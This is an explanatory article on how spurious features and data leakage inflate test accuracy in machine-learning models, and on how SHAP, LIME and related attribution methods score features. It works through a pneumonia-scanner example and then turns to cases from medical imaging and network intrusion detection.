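# Detecting and removing spurious features with SHAP and LIME

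## What makes a feature spurious, and why does test accuracy miss it?

A spurious feature is an input that correlates with the right answer in a model's training data, but the designers do not expect that correlation to hold where people will use the model. The type of scanner that took an X-ray can be a spurious feature, and so can a watermark on a photograph. Feature attribution methods score how much each feature contributed to a model's output, for one example or on average over many. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) and LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) are two widely used feature attribution methods. Designers use them to look for spurious features, which they then try to remove before retraining the model.

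A feature is one input to a model, such as a column of a table, a word of a text or a patch of an image. The label is the answer the model should produce, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". A designer collects examples with known labels, and a training algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs closely match those labels. This procedure doesn't specify how the model should reach the answer. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo et al., 2024) illustrates this with a model that must tell waterbirds from landbirds. The model receives only pictures and labels, with no definition of either kind of bird. If the background is easier to learn than the bird, or is a less noisy guide to the label, the model tends to learn to rely on the background. A spurious feature that the trained model relies on is called a shortcut.

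### Why a random test split rewards a shortcut

Designers set aside a random part of their examples as a test split, train the model on the rest, and report its accuracy on the test split. This catches overfitting, in which a model memorises quirks of its training examples, because a quirk that arose by chance in the training split is unlikely to recur in the test split. But it misses quirks shared by the whole collection. If 80% of the dog photographs in a collection carry a watermark, about 80% of those in any large random part of it will too, so a model that has learned "watermark means dog" will do well on the test split for the same reason it did well in training.

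Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a definition that makes the gap exact. They divide the input into a core part and a spurious part, and they compare the distribution of data in training with the distribution in deployment. For a label y:

- in training, P(y | core, spurious) ≠ P(y | core), so the spurious part adds information about the label;
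- in deployment, P(y | core, spurious) = P(y | core), so it adds none.

A random test split comes from the same distribution as the training data. A larger split estimates accuracy on that distribution more precisely, but it still doesn't measure accuracy on data where the spurious correlation no longer holds.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, built the dog case as an experiment with 4,800 photographs of dogs and 4,800 of cats. They put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, then trained neural networks on these images. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. On a test split with watermarks in the same proportions, these networks scored 0.92, while networks trained on evenly distributed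 watermarks scored 0.89. On test images with evenly distributed watermarks, the networks trained on the uneven watermarks fell to 0.79, while the others stayed at 0.89. A designer with only the first test split would have picked the worse networks. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that the validation split, which designers use to compare candidate models, often also contains the same associations.

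Something similar happens in hospital data without anyone planting a watermark. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays pooled from two institutions. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of the images were labeled pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The network reached an AUC of 0.931 on a test split of the pooled images and 0.815 on images from Indiana University, which were not used in training. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test split. Within each hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the network's AUC was only 0.805 and 0.733.

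Zech and colleagues then deliberately varied the association. They assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from each institution and always with 5% pneumonia overall, and changed only how many of the cases came from each institution. With equal rates at both, the AUC was 0.739 on the test split and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% pneumonia at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it was 0.899 on the test split and 0.641 in Indiana. The stronger accidental association improved the test result even though the model did worse in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough, because the images there included only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the direction is clear enough.

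Models often do worse on outside data than on internal tests. All six radiology models in the review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* did somewhat worse. Shortcuts are only one possible cause, since patients and disease rates also differ between hospitals.

Tanaka and colleagues avoided that ambiguity by working in a domain where they could break the association without changing the right answer. Their model predicts how often one optimisation algorithm will beat another on a given mathematical function, using summary statistics of the function's values. Both algorithms use only the order of the values, so stretching the scale changes the statistics but not how often each algorithm wins. The model's R², the share of variation in the outcome that its predictions account for, fell from 0.85 on ordinary test functions to 0.23 on stretched ones. A model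 that used only statistics unaffected by stretching scored 0.45 on both, and ordinary testing would have ranked it second.

### Confounded features, leakage, proxies and suppressors

Features can look suspicious for different reasons, and some are harmless. A confounder is a variable that influences both a feature and the label, so that the two are associated without one causing the other. In the pooled X-rays, the hospital is a confounder. Technicians place a metal token on the patient to mark left or right, and both the token's appearance and the pneumonia rate differ by hospital, so the token predicts pneumonia. Time can also be a confounder, even within a single machine. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, a study of imaging with light-induced sound, warns that sensor wear or a software update can become associated with disease when researchers enrol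 groups of patients one after the other.

A confounded feature harms a deployed model only if the feature's correlation with the label changes. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon drives both and neither causes the other, but a model that predicted tides from the brightness of the night sky might still do reasonably well. Statisticians would call that correlation spurious because it is not causal. Under the definition used here, brightness is confounded but not spurious, because the moon will keep driving both brightness and tides.

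Leakage is information about the label that is present in the training and test data but will be missing when the model is in use. *Leakage in data mining*, by Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, describes it as information that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". One of its examples is a patient number that predicted the diagnosis. Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008), in *Breast Cancer Identification*, had found it in a data-mining competition with 1,712 training patients. Cancer was present in 36% of the 254 patients with numbers below 20,000, compared with 1% of the 414 between 100,000 and 500,000 and 1.7% of the 1,044 above 4,000,000. The organisers had merged data from different periods to get more cancer cases, so a patient's number indicated which data they came from.

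The pattern also held in the competition's test data, so using the patient number improved the models' test results. One task was to list as many patients as possible who were certain to be healthy. Without the number, the team's models typically included a patient with cancer within the first 200 or so names; with it, they listed about 1,100 before making that mistake. A clinic could expect no such gain from the numbers it gives its own new patients. Leakage therefore inflates the test result every time, and it can leave the model with little else to base its predictions on.

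Signs of treatment can also reveal a diagnosis. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which then shows on the X-ray. The patients who most need the diagnosis do not have a drain yet. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites work by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, who found that a network for detecting collapsed lungs had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without.

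Deleting the patient number would not have fully fixed the competition data. Perlich and colleagues tried to predict a patient's number range from the 117 remaining features, using only harmless spots in the images so that the cancers could not reveal the group. They identified the lowest range with an AUC of 0.865 and the highest with 0.75. A proxy is a feature from which a model can partly or wholly recover a removed feature. It does the same harm as the original to the extent that the model uses it in the original's place. But a proxy may also carry legitimate information of its own, and deleting the proxy removes that information too.

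A suppressor carries no information about the label by itself but helps a model by cancelling noise in another feature. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) give a minimal example in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. Let the label z be −1 or 1. The first feature is x₁ = z + η, where η is noise, and the second is the noise alone, x₂ = η. A model with only x₂ can do no better than chance, but one that computes x₁ − x₂ recovers z perfectly.

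*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example in which a disease depends on blood pressure and not on age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading. A suppressor like age usually improves a model in use, though SHAP and LIME can both give it a high score. It does harm only if its relation to the noise changes, for instance if the model is used on a population whose blood pressure varies with age in a different way.

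### A pneumonia model that reads only the scanner

Zech and colleagues warned that a network could learn a shortcut by treating a portable X-ray scan as a sign of pneumonia. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff take to patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department.

Suppose a model predicts pneumonia from two binary features. The first, o, is 1 if the X-ray shows lung opacity, a cloudy area that is a sign of pneumonia. The second, p, is 1 if a portable scanner took the image. Each feature is 1 for half of the patients, and the two are equal for 80% of them. The trained model ignores o and outputs a probability of 0.1 + 0.8p.

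| Lung opacity (o) | Portable scanner (p) | Share of patients | Model output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40% | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 40% | 0.1 |

The model is exactly right on these data, where 90% of patients with a portable scan have pneumonia, compared with 10% of the others, regardless of how the lung looks. Severity of illness is the confounder, because sicker patients get portable scans at the bedside. Real data are unlikely to be this clean, since opacity would normally help predict pneumonia even when the scanner is known.

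If the model diagnoses pneumonia whenever its output exceeds 0.5, it is correct for 90% of patients in both the training data and a random test split. A rule that diagnosed pneumonia whenever an opacity was found would be correct for 74% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and all of that success would come from the association between opacity and scanner. At a hospital that assigns scanners without regard to illness and where half of the patients have pneumonia, the model is correct for 50% of patients, the same as random guessing.

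Removing p from the inputs might not remove the information it carries. Opacity is a partial proxy for p because it matches the scanner in four out of five patients. A model that reads whole images would have access to other proxies. *An overview of the National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database*, which describes a British collection of COVID-19 scans, says portable machines were expected to be more common among infected patients and names their lower image resolution as a possible confounder. *RoentMod* (2025), a study of chest X-ray models, mentions the supine view, in which the patient lies on their back, as an indicator of sicker patients.

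### The difference between a spurious feature and a relied-on feature

The formula 0.1 + 0.8p doesn't show whether the scanner feature, p, is spurious. The formula would be the same if every hospital reserved portable scanners for patients who probably had pneumonia, and in that case the scanner would be a reliable sign of pneumonia. Calling p spurious is a judgement about how hospitals work and where the model will be used.

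Whether a feature is spurious also depends on what the model is for. Steinmann and colleagues point out that the water behind a bird is spurious if the task is to classify the bird by its own characteristics, but relevant if the task is to classify it by habitat. Zech and colleagues raise a harder case. Sicker patients get bedside scans in many hospitals, so a model that relied on the scanner might stay accurate at a new hospital and still have little clinical value, because a doctor who ordered a bedside scan already knows it was one. The link between scanner and illness may hold across all inpatients but fail among the bedside patients whom the doctor wants to sort, so whether the scanner counts as spurious depends on the intended use.

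Researchers do not agree on the criterion either. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers on the subject and found that 44% treated a correlation as spurious because it fails to generalise to new data and 36% because it is irrelevant to the task. Some papers gave both reasons, and only 12 of the 287 used a causal definition. Bell and Wang object that authors who appeal to generalisation rarely say which new data they mean, and that no correlation survives every conceivable change. The objection is fair, so designers need to say which hospitals, patients and stage of care they have in mind before they can call anything spurious.

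Testing whether a model relies on a feature requires no such judgement. When o is held fixed, switching p from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0.1 to 0.9. When p is held fixed, switching o does not change the output. This shows that the model relies on p and not on o, even to someone who doesn't know what the two columns mean. A feature can also be spurious without a model relying on it. If a second model trained on the same patients never uses the scanner, the scanner is still spurious but does no harm in that model.

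SHAP and LIME can show only how much a model relies on a feature, because they compute their scores from the model's outputs on a set of inputs, and those contain no information about the next hospital. Haufe and colleagues go further, arguing that attributions alone cannot settle whether a feature is confounded, because a high score does not even establish that the feature is associated with the label. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, were more hopeful about detecting the patient number. They thought it was very hard to notice in the raw data and the predictions, but much easier to notice in a list of the features behind a prediction. Their argument assumes that the person reading the list knows a patient number should not predict cancer.

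## How do SHAP and LIME score a feature?

SHAP and LIME both alter some of an input's features, record how the model's output changes, and divide that change among the features. They work with any model that returns a number, because they use only the model's inputs and outputs. They differ in what they substitute for a removed feature and in how they calculate scores from the recorded outputs, so they can pick out the same feature but give it scores of different sizes.

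### LIME fits a linear formula around one case

LIME explains one prediction at a time. It approximates the model near that case with a linear formula short enough for a person to read, and the formula's coefficients are the feature scores.

Ribeiro and colleagues start by describing the case in units a person would recognise. For a text the units are words, and for an image they are superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The case becomes a row of 1s, one for each word or patch it contains. Changing a 1 to a 0 deletes the word or greys out the patch. The model may use a much less readable format, such as a long list of numbers for each word, so LIME translates every row back into an input the model accepts.

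Next, LIME makes thousands of variants of the case by switching off a random selection of the entries. The number it switches off is also random, so some variants are nearly intact and others have lost almost everything. LIME runs the model on each variant z and records the output f(z), which for a classifier is the probability of the class in question.

The formula only has to be right near the original case, so variants that resemble it count for more. LIME weights each variant with a proximity kernel:

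π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here x is the original case, D is a measure of distance and σ is the kernel width. A variant identical to x has a weight of 1, a variant at distance σ has a weight of about 0.37, and one at distance 2σ has a weight of about 0.02. LIME then looks for the linear formula g with the smallest weighted squared loss, summed over all the variants:

Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]²

Here z′ is the variant's row of ones and zeros, and g(z′) = w₀ + w₁z′₁ + w₂z′₂ + ⋯. So w₁ is roughly how much the output rises near this case when the first word or patch is present.

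A text of 300 different words would produce 300 coefficients, which few people would read. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore allow at most K features in the formula. Trying every possible set of K features would take too long, so they use a faster procedure called K-Lasso. The lasso is a regression with a penalty on the size of the coefficients, and a strong penalty forces most of them to exactly zero. LIME relaxes the penalty until K features have entered the formula. It then refits the formula with only those features and no penalty, because the penalty would have made their coefficients too small. The limit of K features can hide a spurious feature. If K is 10 and the watermark is the eleventh most influential feature, it won't appear in the explanation.

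Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the features a model uses. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any one product review, so they knew which words LIME should find. On average, it found more than 90% of them. This is good evidence that LIME works when a model uses only a few words, but the models people need help understanding are usually far more complicated.

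The choice of units also limits what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures as "retro". The sepia tone covers the whole picture, so switching individual patches on and off can't explain the prediction. The lower resolution of a portable X-ray scanner would cause the same problem, since it also affects the whole image.

Tables need a different coding, because a column such as age can't be absent. In the usual solution, described in the LIME software package's documentation, LIME divides each numerical column into four ranges with equal numbers of training examples. An entry is 1 if the variant falls in the same range as the original case or, for a column of categories, has the same category. LIME draws the variant's category at random, in proportion to its frequency in the training data. The package also departs from K-Lasso by default.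 It adds features one at a time when the user wants six or fewer, and otherwise keeps the features with the largest weights in a fit that uses all of them. It fits the formula by ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients slightly.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives what this version of LIME computes when the number of variants is large, assuming numerical columns and no feature selection. If the model is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's own. If the model doesn't use a feature, that feature scores zero, apart from sampling noise. But for some kernel widths, the score of a feature that the model does use can also cancel out to zero. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) had already found in a simplified setting that poor parameter choices can make LIME miss important features.

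The pneumonia model from the first section, with its output of 0.1 + 0.8p, is simple enough to do by hand. Take a patient with lung opacity and a portable scan (o = 1 and p = 1), whose output is 0.9. Every variant with the same scanner type as this patient also has an output of 0.9, and every variant with the other type has an output of 0.1, regardless of opacity. The following formula therefore fits all the variants exactly:

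g = 0.1 + 0 · (same opacity) + 0.80 · (same scanner type)

LIME gives opacity a score of 0 and the scanner a score of 0.80. The kernel makes no difference here, because a formula with no error anywhere has the smallest loss under any weights. (Ridge regression would pull the 0.80 down very slightly.)

### SP-LIME chooses which cases to show

Each explanation covers one case, and a designer with 10,000 cases can't read them all. If the designer picks cases at random, many of the explanations will be nearly the same. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added a submodular pick, SP-LIME, which chooses a varied set of B cases, where B is the number the designer is willing to read.

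SP-LIME first runs LIME on every case and puts the absolute scores into a table W, with a row for each case and a column for each feature. It then gives each feature j an overall importance, Iⱼ, which is the square root of the sum of its column. A set of cases V "covers" a feature if the feature has a score above zero in at least one of them. The value of the set is the total importance of the features it covers:

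c(V) = Σ Iⱼ, summed over every feature j that V covers

A second case with the same features as the first adds nothing to this total. Finding the best possible set is too slow for large collections, so SP-LIME builds one greedily, each time adding the case that raises the total most. The result is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total. This guarantee relies on submodularity, which means that the amount a case would add never increases as the set grows.

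For the pneumonia model, every patient's row in W has 0 for opacity and 0.80 for the scanner, so one patient is enough to cover every feature with a nonzero weight. In a realistic model, SP-LIME tends to show features that matter in many cases first, so a shortcut that affects only a few patients may not appear among the explanations the designer is willing to inspect.

### SHAP averages over the order in which features become known

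SHAP scores features using a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which treats the features as the players and the model's output as the payoff.

To apply Shapley's method, SHAP needs a number for what the model would output if it knew only some of the features. Most models can't run with features missing, so someone has to decide what to put in the gaps. The rule for doing this is the value function, v(S), where S is the set of known features. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, describe the interventional value function as the more widely used choice:

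v(S) = average over X of f(x_S, X_rest)

Marginal SHAP keeps the known features at their values in the case x, copies the remaining features from an example X drawn from the data, runs the model on this mixture, and averages the outputs over many draws. It draws X without regard to the known features, whereas conditional SHAP fills in the remaining features with values that are likely given the known ones.

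How much a feature adds to a model's expected output can depend on which other features are already known. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) illustrates this with a model that outputs a disease risk of 80 for people with both a fever and a cough, and 0 for everyone else. If all four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the average output is 20. For a person with both symptoms, learning about the fever first raises the expected output from 20 to 40, and learning about the cough then raises it to 80, so the fever adds 20 and the cough 40. In the opposite order, the cough adds 20 and the fever 40. SHAP averages over the two orders and gives each symptom 30. When Lundberg and colleagues asked 34 people to divide the 60-point increase between the symptoms, an equal split was the most popular answer.

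With d features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that doesn't include i, including the empty set. The second bracket is how much the expected output changes when i joins the features in S. In the first bracket, |S| is the number of features in S, and the exclamation mark means factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1). Laberge and Pequignot (2022), in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, explain this bracket as the fraction of all d! orderings of the features in which those in S come first and i comes next. With three features, i comes first in a third of the orderings, so the bracket is 1/3 for the empty set.

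The scores always add up to the model's output for the case minus its average output, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. A feature that never changes the value function gets a score of zero, and adding any number of such features leaves the other scores unchanged. Two features that contribute equally to every set get equal scores. SHAP is also consistent, meaning that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much to every set as before, the feature's score can't fall. Lundberg and Lee used earlier results from game theory to show that, for a given value function, only one additive scoring method is locally accurate and consistent and gives missing features a score of zero. This result strongly supports Shapley's formula but doesn't show which value function to use.

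For the pneumonia model and the patient with o = 1 and p = 1, the value function has four entries:

| Known features | v(S) | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | Half of all patients have an output of 0.9 and half 0.1 |
| Opacity | 0.5 | The scanner is still unknown, and opacity doesn't affect the output |
| Scanner | 0.9 | The scanner settles the output |
| Both | 0.9 | The same |

The two orderings each have a weight of ½. The scanner's score is ½ × (0.9 − 0.5) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.40. Opacity's score is ½ × (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.9) = 0. The two scores add up to 0.40, which is the output of 0.9 minus the average of 0.5.

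### Why the scanner scores 0.80 in one method and 0.40 in the other

LIME and SHAP compare this patient's scanner with different things, and neither score is more correct than the other. LIME compares it with the other type of scanner, and the outputs differ by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.80. SHAP compares it with the scanner of a randomly drawn patient. Half the time that patient also had a portable scan and the output doesn't change, so the average difference is 0.40.

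The SHAP score therefore depends on how common portable scanners are, while the LIME score for this model does not. If 90% of patients had portable scans, the average output would be 0.82 and the scanner's SHAP score for this patient would be 0.08, even though the model's formula would be the same. For a patient with a fixed scanner, the score would be −0.72. A designer who sees a small SHAP score for a watermark on a watermarked photograph should therefore check whether nearly all the photographs have one.

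Scores can also be on different scales. According to the SHAP package's documentation, the default scores for a two-class model built with XGBoost, a popular tool for training tree models, add up to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of "yes" and the probability of "no". On that scale, our patient's output is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, and the average is 0. The scanner would therefore score 2.2, which can't be meaningfully compared with LIME's 0.80.

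### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP make the calculation affordable

The number of sets S doubles with each extra feature. Thirty features produce more than a billion sets, and for each set SHAP has to average over many draws from the data.

Lundberg and Lee found a way to estimate the scores by regression, much as LIME does. KernelSHAP takes a sample of sets, computes v(S) for each, and fits a linear formula in which each feature is 1 if it belongs to the set and 0 if it doesn't. They proved that the coefficients equal the Shapley values if the regression covers all the sets and weights each one by

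π(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of different sets of that size. With four features, each set of one or three features has a weight of 1/4, and each set of two has a weight of 1/8. The sets that tell most about a single feature are those in which it is nearly alone or nearly the only one missing. LIME's kernel, by contrast, gives high weight only to variants that are nearly intact, and Lundberg and Lee point out that its formula doesn't in general recover Shapley values.

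The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the formula to equal the average output when no feature is known and the actual output when all are known. In the pneumonia example, these two conditions fix the intercept at 0.5 and the sum of the two scores at 0.40. The two remaining sets, {opacity} and {scanner}, have values of 0.5 and 0.9, which scores of 0 for opacity and 0.40 for the scanner fit exactly. Using this kernel in LIME would not have changed its score of 0.80 to 0.40, because the difference came from what replaces the scanner, not from the weights.

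KernelSHAP works with any model, but its scores contain some random error when it uses only a sample of the sets. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg, Erion and Lee introduced in a 2018 paper, computes exact scores for decision trees and tree ensembles. A decision tree sends an input through a series of yes/no splits until it reaches a leaf, which holds an output, and a tree ensemble combines the outputs of many trees. Because many different sets S lead to the same leaf, TreeSHAP goes down each tree once and tracks what proportion of all the sets would reach each branch. It counts sets of different sizes separately because the Shapley weight depends on size. It then adds up the scores from the individual trees, which is valid because the Shapley values of a sum of models are the sums of their Shapley values.

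This reduces the number of operations from the order of T · L · 2ᵈ to T · L · D², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree, d the number of features and D the greatest depth. With 100 features and a depth of 10, the last factor falls from about 10³⁰ to 100. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from a model of that size with 1,000 trees in 0.08 seconds. The speed matters most when a designer wants scores for a whole dataset. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) estimated that methods that treat the model as a black box would have taken almost two days of processor time to produce low-noise SHAP values for its kidney-disease data, which had 333 features and 10,745 patient visits.

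TreeSHAP has two ways of filling in missing features. If the user provides a background dataset, which can be as small as 100 to 1,000 random examples, the SHAP package uses interventional SHAP. Otherwise, it follows the tree and weights each branch by how many training examples went down it. For a tree that splits only on the scanner, the two methods give the same answer as long as the background dataset has the same share of portable scans as the training data. But if 60 of 100 background patients happened to have portable scans, the average output would be 0.58 and our patient's scanner would score 0.32 instead of 0.40.

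### The aggregate SHAP value

SHAP scores describe single cases, but a designer often wants one ranking of features for the whole model. The usual measure is the aggregate SHAP value, which is the mean of a feature's absolute SHAP values over many inputs. In the pneumonia data, the scanner scores 0.40 for half of the patients and −0.40 for the other half, so its plain average would be zero, but its aggregate value is 0.40. The aggregate value for opacity is 0, though Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that an aggregate value of zero does not in general prove that a model ignores a feature.

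Averaging hides shortcuts that are strong but rare, so designers who look only at a bar chart of aggregate values can miss them. Suppose only 1% of patients had portable scans and the model still output 0.1 + 0.8p. The scanner would score about 0.79 for each of those patients and −0.008 for everyone else. Its aggregate value would be only 0.016, so it could easily rank below a dozen harmless features. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg and colleagues plotted the individual scores for a model of mortality in the general US population and found risk factors that were rare but had large effects.

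### Gradient and relevance methods

Neural networks allow another approach, because software can compute the gradient of the output, which is how fast the output changes as each input number changes. A plain gradient can miss a feature whose effect has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the only reason the output isn't 0. Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline such as a black image, moves in a straight line to the actual input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies it by the distance each feature has moved:

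IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In their example the average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which is the full change in the output. In general, the scores add up to the model's output for the input minus its output for the baseline. If we treat the two columns of the pneumonia table as continuous numbers and use a patient with o = 0 and p = 0 as the baseline, our patient's scanner scores 0.80 and opacity scores 0.

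SmoothGrad addresses another weakness of gradients, which can differ sharply between images that look identical to a person. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, add random noise to an image, compute the gradient for each noisy copy, and average the results. They saw little improvement beyond about 50 copies and judged the maps mostly by eye. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time, dividing it among the units of each layer until it reaches the input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, class it among the methods defined by a conservation rule, which governs how a fixed quantity is divided as it passes back. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that because the division depends on the network's internal structure, a feature can receive different scores in two networks that give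 identical outputs for every input.

### What the scores do not claim

A feature can have a high score without causing the outcome. Our patient's score of 0.40 measures how much the feature contributes to the model's output. Using a fixed scanner would lower that output to 0.1 but wouldn't affect the patient's pneumonia.

The mistake is harder to spot when the feature looks like something a person could usefully change. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated a company's customers with known causes of renewal, then trained a model to predict who would renew a subscription. SHAP gave higher scores to customers who had reported more bugs. Customers who needed the product more were more likely both to report bugs and to renew, but reporting a bug had no effect on renewal and encountering one made it less likely.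 Sales staff gave larger discounts to less interested customers, so larger discounts lowered the predicted chance of renewal, although they actually raised it slightly. Advertising also scored highly but had no effect. SHAP had described the model correctly in each case. Dillon and colleagues, who include SHAP's creator Scott Lundberg, say these correlations are useful for forecasting revenue but misleading for deciding what to change.

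A feature that doesn't help the model, or even makes its predictions worse, can also score as highly as one that helps, because standard SHAP and LIME scores don't use the true labels. Permutation importance uses the labels to measure how much the error grows when one feature's values are shuffled among the test cases. In the pneumonia training data, shuffling the scanner column would cut accuracy from 90% to 50%. At the hospital that assigns scanners without regard to illness, accuracy is already 50% and shuffling doesn't change it, but the scanner's aggregate SHAP value is still 0.40 if half of the patients there have portable scans. The SHAP package can also explain a model's loss instead of its output, which requires the labels.

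Even permutation importance leaves the model unchanged, whereas a designer who removes a feature normally trains a new model on the remaining ones. A model trained on opacity alone could be right for 74% of the patients in the training data. Removing the scanner feature and retraining would therefore lower accuracy on those data by 16 percentage points, compared with 40 for shuffling the scanner column and keeping the old model.

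## How do designers use the scores to find a suspicious feature?

A model with 50 features has 500,000 SHAP values across 10,000 cases, and those values don't show which features are spurious. Designers usually start by ranking the features for the whole model and investigating where the top ones come from. They then examine single cases and groups of cases, because a ranking can miss a shortcut that affects only part of the data.

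### Ranking the features

Designers rank the features by aggregate SHAP value and look for one near the top that should be of little use in predicting the label, such as a row number, or for a single feature that outweighs all the others. They often start looking because a test result seems too good.

In *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Vela and Pellicer (2026) trained a model to recognise attacks in Kitsune, a public dataset of network traffic, using only ports, IP addresses and timestamps. They measured its performance by F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of attacks that the model detects), averaged equally over the classes. The model scored 0.984, which was surprisingly high for so few features. SHAP ranked the timestamp as the most important feature. Kitsune joins together recordings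 from separate sessions, one for each type of attack, so the model could infer the type of attack from the time of an event. Without the timestamp, the score fell to 0.662. Vela and Pellicer then added an automated test that fails if anyone puts an absolute time back among the features.

The researchers used SHAP to find the timestamp column, but a lower score after removing a feature doesn't show that the feature is spurious, because removing a useful one lowers the score too. The evidence that the timestamp was spurious came from how the Kitsune dataset was put together, which no attribution could reveal. Vela and Pellicer also checked UNSW-NB15, another traffic dataset with absolute times, and did not find the same problem.

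### Questions to ask about a high-ranking feature

Designers ask whether the model will have the feature's value when it makes a prediction, who or what produces that value, and whether its link to the label would hold elsewhere.

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) shows why it matters when a feature becomes available. Ten models predicted heart disease from survey data, each with an AUC of about 0.89. Two of the features were signs that a person had already received a diagnosis. Without these features, every model's AUC fell to about 0.84. People who need screening have no diagnosis yet, so the lower figure is the relevant one.

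Accuracy doesn't always fall so visibly when a leaked feature is removed. A tutorial for Shapash, a software package that displays SHAP scores, deliberately includes a leak in a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The leaked feature is the survival rate among passengers with the same title, such as Mr or Mrs, calculated from the labels of all passengers, including those in the test split. Removing it lowered test accuracy only from 0.803 to 0.798, probably because the titles themselves remained in the data and carried much of the same information. The tutorial's checklist includes checking that every feature is available at prediction time, which would catch this leak despite the small change in accuracy.

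A feature can also look medically sensible and still fail this check. In *Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification* (2026), the important features included serum creatinine and haemoglobin, which a doctor would expect. But many of these measurements are consequences of established kidney disease or part of its definition. When the researchers removed the kidney-function, urine and blood measurements and retrained, accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.89, a drop that the SHAP ranking alone could not have shown. The full model may be good at recognising patients whose disease is already established, but its accuracy is poor evidence that it could detect the disease early.

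Designers can expose a suspicious feature that looks technical and harmless by asking who or what produces its value. For example, network packets carry a time-to-live counter, which the sender's operating system commonly sets to 64 on Linux and Mac or 128 on Windows, and which each router along the way reduces by one. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) points out that a model can use this counter to memorise which machine sent the traffic. If all the attacks in a dataset came from one machine, the model can identify them perfectly by recognising that machine, without learning anything about attacks.

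Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, make the same check without attributions. They rank the fields of encrypted network traffic by their statistical association with the label, then ask whether each top field's meaning explains the association. The meaning of a checksum or a hardware identifier usually doesn't explain it. They also compare a field's distribution within each class across two datasets to find out whether the association is likely to hold elsewhere.

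Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) combined that kind of comparison with SHAP in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*. They trained four small models to detect attacks on an industrial network. Port numbers are a known shortcut in such data, so they had replaced the numbers with four broad categories. All four models reached an F1 of about 0.97. They computed SHAP values for the two best models on 200 test cases and found that the five leading features were all port categories. Those five made up 83% of the total importance in a decision tree and 73% in a small neural network.

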